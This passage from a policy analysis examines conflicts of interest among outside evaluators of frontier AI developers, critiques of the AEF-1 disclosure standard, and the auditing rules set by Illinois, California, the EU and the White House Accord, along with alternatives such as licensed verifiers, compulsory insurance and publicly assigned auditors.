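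His best objection concerns the word "simultaneously" in the employment question. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. He gives three cases:

- One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company's research speed, and METR's report answered "No" on simultaneous employment.
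- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the OpenAI model GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his old job.

The first case is less damning than it sounds. "No" was the correct answer to the question, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, which went beyond what the checklist asked. The general duty in section 2.4 to disclose potential conflicts is broad enough to cover a pending job offer, and Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch one.

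Specific prompts matter, though, because people filling in a form tend to answer the questions on it. Cunningham's case suggests that the general duty was not enough. The checklist exists for readers who don't know where he had worked, even if everybody in the field did. One more question, covering work for the developer or its competitors in the past four years and any talks about future work, would close this gap with almost no effort.

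Another gap in Section 2.2 is that it mentions only control by the developer being tested. In theory, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held but could still do the assessment. Bak-Coleman reads the section correctly, but his example, Goodfire, is weak. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over it, and an investor with a small stake normally doesn't. He proposes a model from two American heart associations, whose panels treat a tie to a competing drug maker as relevant. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could similarly keep anyone with a tie to a competing developer from deciding its final conclusions.

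He also complains that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. He imagines a founder of an AI company who gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator with money from their father, who also invested in the AI company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Disclosing a spouse's or dependant's shares would not reveal the sister's. The full scenario is far-fetched, but each part is ordinary, and a general question about close relatives would reveal most of it.

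An evaluator that wants to examine a developer's next model has to stay on good terms with that developer, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this pressure. Adan and colleagues, who view the standard much more favorably, describe the same limit because AEF-1 applies to one evaluation and presupposes that the evaluator already has access. They would also test whether the evaluator could try hard to break a model without risking its access to the next one. METR conceded in August that its need for good relations had affected some of its drafting. Transluce is in a similar position because its pilot at OpenAI could lead to a fuller assessment.

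Better contracts would remove some of this pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that a developer cannot restrict them once the evaluator finds something worrying. The paper also warns against giving the developer too much control over the evaluator's notes. These terms would protect a review that is under way, but they would not oblige the developer to invite the evaluator back. Only the developer or a legislature can create that obligation, so its absence from a standard written by evaluators is understandable. The standard could still require evaluators to disclose any negotiations for further work, so that readers would at least know how much an evaluator stood to lose.

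Adan and colleagues offer some evidence that dependence of this kind matters. They examined twelve African AI evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025, and recorded who designed each one and who controlled its computing, data, funding and access to models. Where the designers did not control those resources, the project never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the link is partly a result of how they defined independence, which includes the freedom to continue without a provider's approval. They also count charitable grants as resources the evaluator controls, and a provider's free credits as only partly so. By those criteria, METR's donations would count in its favour and its free use of the companies' models would not. But because they assume that evaluators control grant money, their study cannot test Bak-Coleman's suspicion of donors.

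His last objection is that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. If so, a report on Anthropic could disclose that an evaluator's spouse owns a few Anthropic shares but not that the evaluator's largest donor owns far more. A disclosure rule would need a threshold, since anyone with a pension probably owns a little of Google or Microsoft. Evaluators might also struggle to get wealthy donors to disclose private holdings. But they could ask their largest few donors and publish any refusal, as METR and Transluce already publish what developers withhold.

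METR's own policy sets a stricter test than the checklist. Staff write down every potential conflict in full, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This resembles the SEC's test for financial auditors. Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole group and believes the Forum's funding would fail. But METR wrote the test for individual staff on a particular assessment, where the remedy is to take someone off the work. That remedy can't fix a problem with the donors as a whole, which would require finding different funding.

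### The stricter design in *Frontier AI Auditing*

A month after the Forum updated AEF-1, Miles Brundage and colleagues published a paper proposing a much more demanding design. Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024 and now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside auditing of AI companies. The paper goes further than AEF-1 on three of the points that Bak-Coleman raises.

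The employment question covers only current jobs, but Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. Such a rule would have kept Cunningham off METR's work on OpenAI for a time, though he could have worked on the other three companies in the same report. It would also stop auditors from going straight to a developer they had just examined, which would make a job offer during an audit much less attractive. However, it would reduce the number of available reviewers in an already small field.

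The paper would ban lead auditors from holding shares, which goes further than AEF-1's reliance on disclosure. It also treats heavy reliance on a single client as a threat, and calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without depending on the company under audit.

AEF-1 sets a minimum standard that an evaluation either meets or does not, while the paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1, the most limited, corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to soon reach level 2, where auditors judge risk across the whole company instead of one system. Auditors take less for granted at level 3 and less still at level 4, where they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper proposes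 pilots to make levels 3 and 4 workable.

The autumn placements do not fit neatly on this scale. METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to level 2, because it extends to company practices. Apollo has enough time at OpenAI for level 2, but it examines agreed claims rather than the whole company. The levels show how much of a company a review covers, whereas an evaluator could meet every condition of AEF-1 in a narrow review that leaves most of the company unexamined.

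The two documents share authors. Of the seven people named first on AEF-1, Stosz, Foster, Chen and George Balston, who is at AVERI, also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Eleven of the paper's 48 authors came from AVERI, METR, Apollo or Transluce. It is a little surprising that some of the same people proposed cooling-off periods in January after helping to write a standard without them in December. The likely explanation is that AEF-1 describes what evaluators could already sign up to, whereas the paper calls its own vision "deliberately ambitious". (Listing as an author did not mean that someone endorsed every claim, or that an employer did.)

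The paper urges governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, which would bring the authors' employers more work. But the cooling-off periods and limits on shareholding would restrict those organisations and their staff, so at least part of the advice goes against the authors' interests.

The paper also recommends a non-profit to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would have the final say over its standards. AEF-1 has no such body to enforce it, though the Forum itself wrote in a September letter that conditions like these should increasingly be "standardized, codified, and enforced". For now, evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, and readers like Bak-Coleman have to find the missing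 answers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a single independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators would then not have to seek money from developers or billionaires, provided that the clearinghouse did not depend on the same donors.

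## Audit laws and the White House Accord: who picks and pays the auditor

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under private agreements that the companies can let lapse. Governments were already writing rules when those agreements began. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and California will register and approve auditors. The EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluators, and six companies signed a one-page pledge at the White House. All of these measures let the developer choose who examines it.

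### Illinois and California

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none in May 2026, six days after the Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It became law in July. California and New York have similar laws on advanced AI, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Skadden. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

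Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer writes and publishes a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An auditor then assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor does not decide whether the AI is safe, so a developer that set a lax threshold for dangerous capabilities and kept to it could pass. Still, an auditor working under this law could probably have seen the thresholds that OpenAI did not share with METR when METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

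California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The law does not require developers to hire one, but it gives them an incentive. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard will count as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

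An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded developers who met an approved body's standards from such lawsuits. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, reported in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the bill had failed, but the legislature passed the revised version without the shield. The bill's author described it as the first framework of its kind in the country (Sen. McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). This overstates its novelty, since Connecticut had already enacted a pilot scheme in the spring that lets the state approve up to five verifiers.

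The second California law deals with auditors' conduct. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a covered AI audit must first join a public register, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it would not cover much of METR's and Apollo's work.

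Illinois therefore requires audits but has no body to approve the auditors, while California will approve auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The two systems might complement each other if developers chose California-approved firms for their Illinois audits, but neither state requires this.

### The EU code and the White House Accord

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

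Signatories to the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody suitable. The second exception makes sense in a small field, but it also means a developer benefits if its search fails. The code treats 20 business days as reasonable for most tests, a figure that also appears in AEF-1. OpenAI signed the code and offered SecureBio five days with Astra. That may still be compatible with the code if other evaluators had longer.

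The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is much less detailed. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia committed their companies to four layers of control, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company must monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and give the results to a committee of its board. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

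The Accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Desai (2026) objected in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define independence or explain who is qualified to be an auditor. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but her objection is correct. In her example, a firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, and the developer would still have kept its promise. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, which leaves the companies to fill the gaps themselves.

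| | Illinois | California | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer; fee cannot depend on the result | Developer, at market rates; fee cannot depend on the result | Not specified | Not specified |
| Independence | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | No operational or management dependence; no job talks during the audit | No financial, operational or management dependence | Not defined |
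| Who sees the results | Public and state, with the developer's redactions | Client; verifiers report to the state on their own methods and funding | EU's AI Office, with the developer's report on the model | Committee of the developer's board |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | None guaranteed | Adequate access, information and time | None specified |
| If the auditor is lenient | No penalty for the auditor | Loss of approval or registration, and possible referral for prosecution | No penalty for the evaluator | Nothing |

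### What the Illinois audit leaves to the developer

The Illinois rule on financial interests would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire as an auditor, because Anthropic has invested in it. OpenAI could still hire Goodfire, because the rule covers only ties between an auditor and its client. The law does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to its own customers, could audit Anthropic. The law also sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, and no waiting period for staff who move between the two.

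California goes further by barring registered auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a client while they are auditing it. This would have applied to the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company, if that assessment had been a covered audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final version mentions only the ban during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client soon after finishing.

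Illinois gives auditors a stronger legal right to evidence than any evaluator has under a private agreement. Developers must give them all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. But a developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These precautions are sensible for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but applying them to thousands of pages of safety records would make it difficult for an auditor to defend a finding that the developer disputed.

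Employees may also hesitate to speak to the auditor. The law protects safety staff who tell state or federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a danger, but it does not list the auditor as a protected recipient. Illinois amended its general whistleblower law at the same time, which may fill the gap. Until a court decides, an engineer would have clearer legal protection reporting a fault to the attorney general than to the auditor.

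The developer has 30 days to publish the auditor's report and redacts it first. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. State officials get the redacted copy. Legislators exempted full copies from public records requests, so they seem to have expected officials to hold them sometimes, but the law does not clearly entitle the state to one.

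The developer can also bind the auditor to confidentiality, and the law does not let the auditor dispute a redaction in public. METR can publicly dispute redactions at Anthropic under terms the company offered voluntarily in October. The best private agreement of 2026 therefore handles publication better than the only American audit mandate, but a developer cannot withdraw the mandate after a bad report.

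Developers that skip the audit face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $1 million figure is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and roughly what Brundage and colleagues think a thorough audit would cost, so a company that cared only about money might risk the first fine. Most would probably comply, because being the one developer that refused an audit would be embarrassing and the attorney general could sue again. A developer that hired an undemanding auditor would avoid that embarrassment. The attorney general could argue that the auditor lacked the competence the law requires, but would have to show this from a report that the developer had redacted.

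### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, already requires every service with more than 45 million monthly users there to hire and pay an independent firm to audit it each year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its legal duties, such as explaining why it removed a post, assessing the risks its service creates for elections or children, and giving researchers data. Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024.

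The EU's Digital Services Act is much stricter on independence than the Illinois law. An auditor may not sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Fees cannot depend on the result. The auditor has access to the platform's data and premises, and its opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month to explain what it will change or why it won't. The European Commission sees the unredacted report, can question the auditor, and can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

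In 2021, before the law passed, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute warned that the platforms could capture their auditors, because there were so few very large platforms that each client would matter a great deal to the firms competing for it. The market developed much as they had feared. Large accountancy and consulting firms did most of the first audits, including EY for Facebook, Instagram and Google's services and KPMG for TikTok. These firms earn far more from other work for big companies, and a rule that covers only related services for a year does not remove their hope of future business.

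The clearest weakness of the first round of audits was the benchmarks. The law uses broad terms, such as a "timely" response to a complaint, and the Commission's detailed rules require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose a platform considers ten days timely and answers 97% of complaints within ten days. An auditor that accepts this benchmark will report compliance, but one that thinks three days is timely may not, even if both measure response times correctly. Researchers and campaigners who read the first reports complained that auditors interpreted the same duty differently, which made platforms hard to compare, and that the reports contained little about risks to society.

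Some auditors also declined to give an opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They had good reason to avoid prejudging a legal case, but this left readers without an independent opinion on some of the most contested questions. The Commission opened its cases against X, TikTok and Meta before the first audit reports appeared, so the audits did not prompt them.

This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, because nobody has rechecked the platforms and published how far the auditors were wrong. The audits may also have led platforms to document their decisions and fix faults before the auditor arrived, which would not show in the reports. They do show that auditors can have wide discretion over standards even under strict rules about money. Illinois auditors will have more discretion, because the developer writes the framework as well as the benchmarks.

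### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed a system she calls regulatory markets. The government would set a required outcome, for example that no model gives a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. It would then license private regulators to write the detailed rules and compete for developers' business, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. According to LawAI, a bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would apply a version of this to the largest developers. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has compared the idea to bank supervision, supports another version, which the non-profit Fathom has turned into model legislation.

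The best argument for this design is that officials know less about AI than the people building it, and a rule written into law may be obsolete in a year. A private verifier can hire specialists at market salaries and change its tests every month. Competition should also reward verifiers that find cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety, which a single government inspector has little reason to look for.

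But developers also prefer a verifier that asks less of them. Hadfield's answer is to license verifiers, so that one that clears dangerous models would lose the right to operate. How well this works depends partly on how many clients the verifier has. Suppose it has three, each paying $1 million a year, and one will leave if it gets a critical report. An honest verifier would keep $2 million, while a lenient one would keep all $3 million unless the government caught it and took away its licence. Leniency would therefore be more profitable that year if the chance of being caught were below one in three. With 30 clients, the threshold would be one in 30. The market for auditing the largest AI developers is much closer to the three-client case.

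The government also has to be able to tell when a verifier has failed. Gujarat's regulator could have sent someone to measure the smoke again. A verifier that wrongly approves a dangerous AI model may look successful for years because such disasters are rare, and the government may learn of the mistake only when one happens. Licensing verifiers therefore requires officials who can repeat some of their tests, but if the government has those officials, part of the argument for private verifiers no longer holds.

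### Compulsory insurance

LawAI's article objects that verifiers whom developers choose and pay have a financial reason to be lenient, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. A verifier that misjudges a model may lose its reputation, but an insurer would have to pay claims out of its own capital. It would therefore have reason to inspect developers thoroughly, charge careless ones more, and refuse to cover the worst. Developers could still shop for a cheap insurer, but an insurer that underestimated risks to win business would lose money on it.

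Insurers have played this role before. In the nineteenth century, American insurers sent their own inspectors to check the steam boilers they covered, because they had to pay for explosions. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which designs and habits were dangerous. Nobody has comparable records for an AI system that helps someone start an epidemic, so an insurer would have to base its premium on expert guesses, and might charge far too much or refuse to sell cover. A legal requirement to have insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer would sell a policy.

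Insurers also limit what they will pay, so the larger a disaster is, the smaller the share of its cost they have an incentive to prevent. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year, but only $1 million of that falls on the insurer. An inspection regime costing $5 million that halved the risk would save society $50 million a year but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for it.

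American nuclear power shows how governments tend to deal with risks that private insurers won't fully cover. Since 1957, nuclear plant operators have had to carry private insurance, but Congress capped their total liability because insurers would not cover a full-scale accident. Public inspectors still do most of the checking. Insurance would probably work better for frequent, moderate AI harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, because claims would soon accumulate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already certifies AI agents against its own standard. Desai reports that it now offers this certification with the American accountants' institute and retests the agents every quarter.

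### A public body that assigns the auditor

A public body could choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers, the central feature of the Gujarat experiment. A developer could then no longer pick the most lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Illinois already has part of this system, because the state will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering its law. Adding audit fees to that charge would be a small legal change, though the fees would be much larger than the administrative costs.

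In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to certain new bonds, because banks chose their own agencies and had shopped for generous ratings before the financial crisis. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never set up the board.

Headcount alone may not be the problem, although the usual objection is that the specialised AI evaluators have only a few hundred staff between them. Apollo's team of six will spend about two person-years on its four months at OpenAI, so examining a dozen developers in the same way each year would take about 24 person-years. It is harder to find people who understand, say, both virology and language models and have no recent tie to the company. The public body would do better to keep a list of qualified teams for each kind of risk and rotate developers among them than to draw at random from so few people, but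 it would need enough expertise to judge the teams.

A public body can also be captured by a government that wants its national companies to succeed, or by the companies themselves. An agency that approves only lenient auditors affects every audit, not just one, as a developer does when it picks a lenient auditor. Publishing the reasons for each assignment would make capture easier to detect.

### Testing by the government itself

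A government laboratory does not depend on the developer for fees or future contracts. It can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private firm may see, and keep a team together between reviews. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a state can recruit people able to test the most advanced models. But developers give the institute access voluntarily, so it has the same need for good relations with them that METR acknowledged in August.

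Voluntary testing also changes with politics. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests to the federal government. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Inspectors whose jobs can disappear and return within 17 months will have difficulty building the experience that bank examiners rely on.

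The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. But the office can evaluate a model only if the documents it has requested are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk, so for routine assurance it still depends on evaluators the developers choose.
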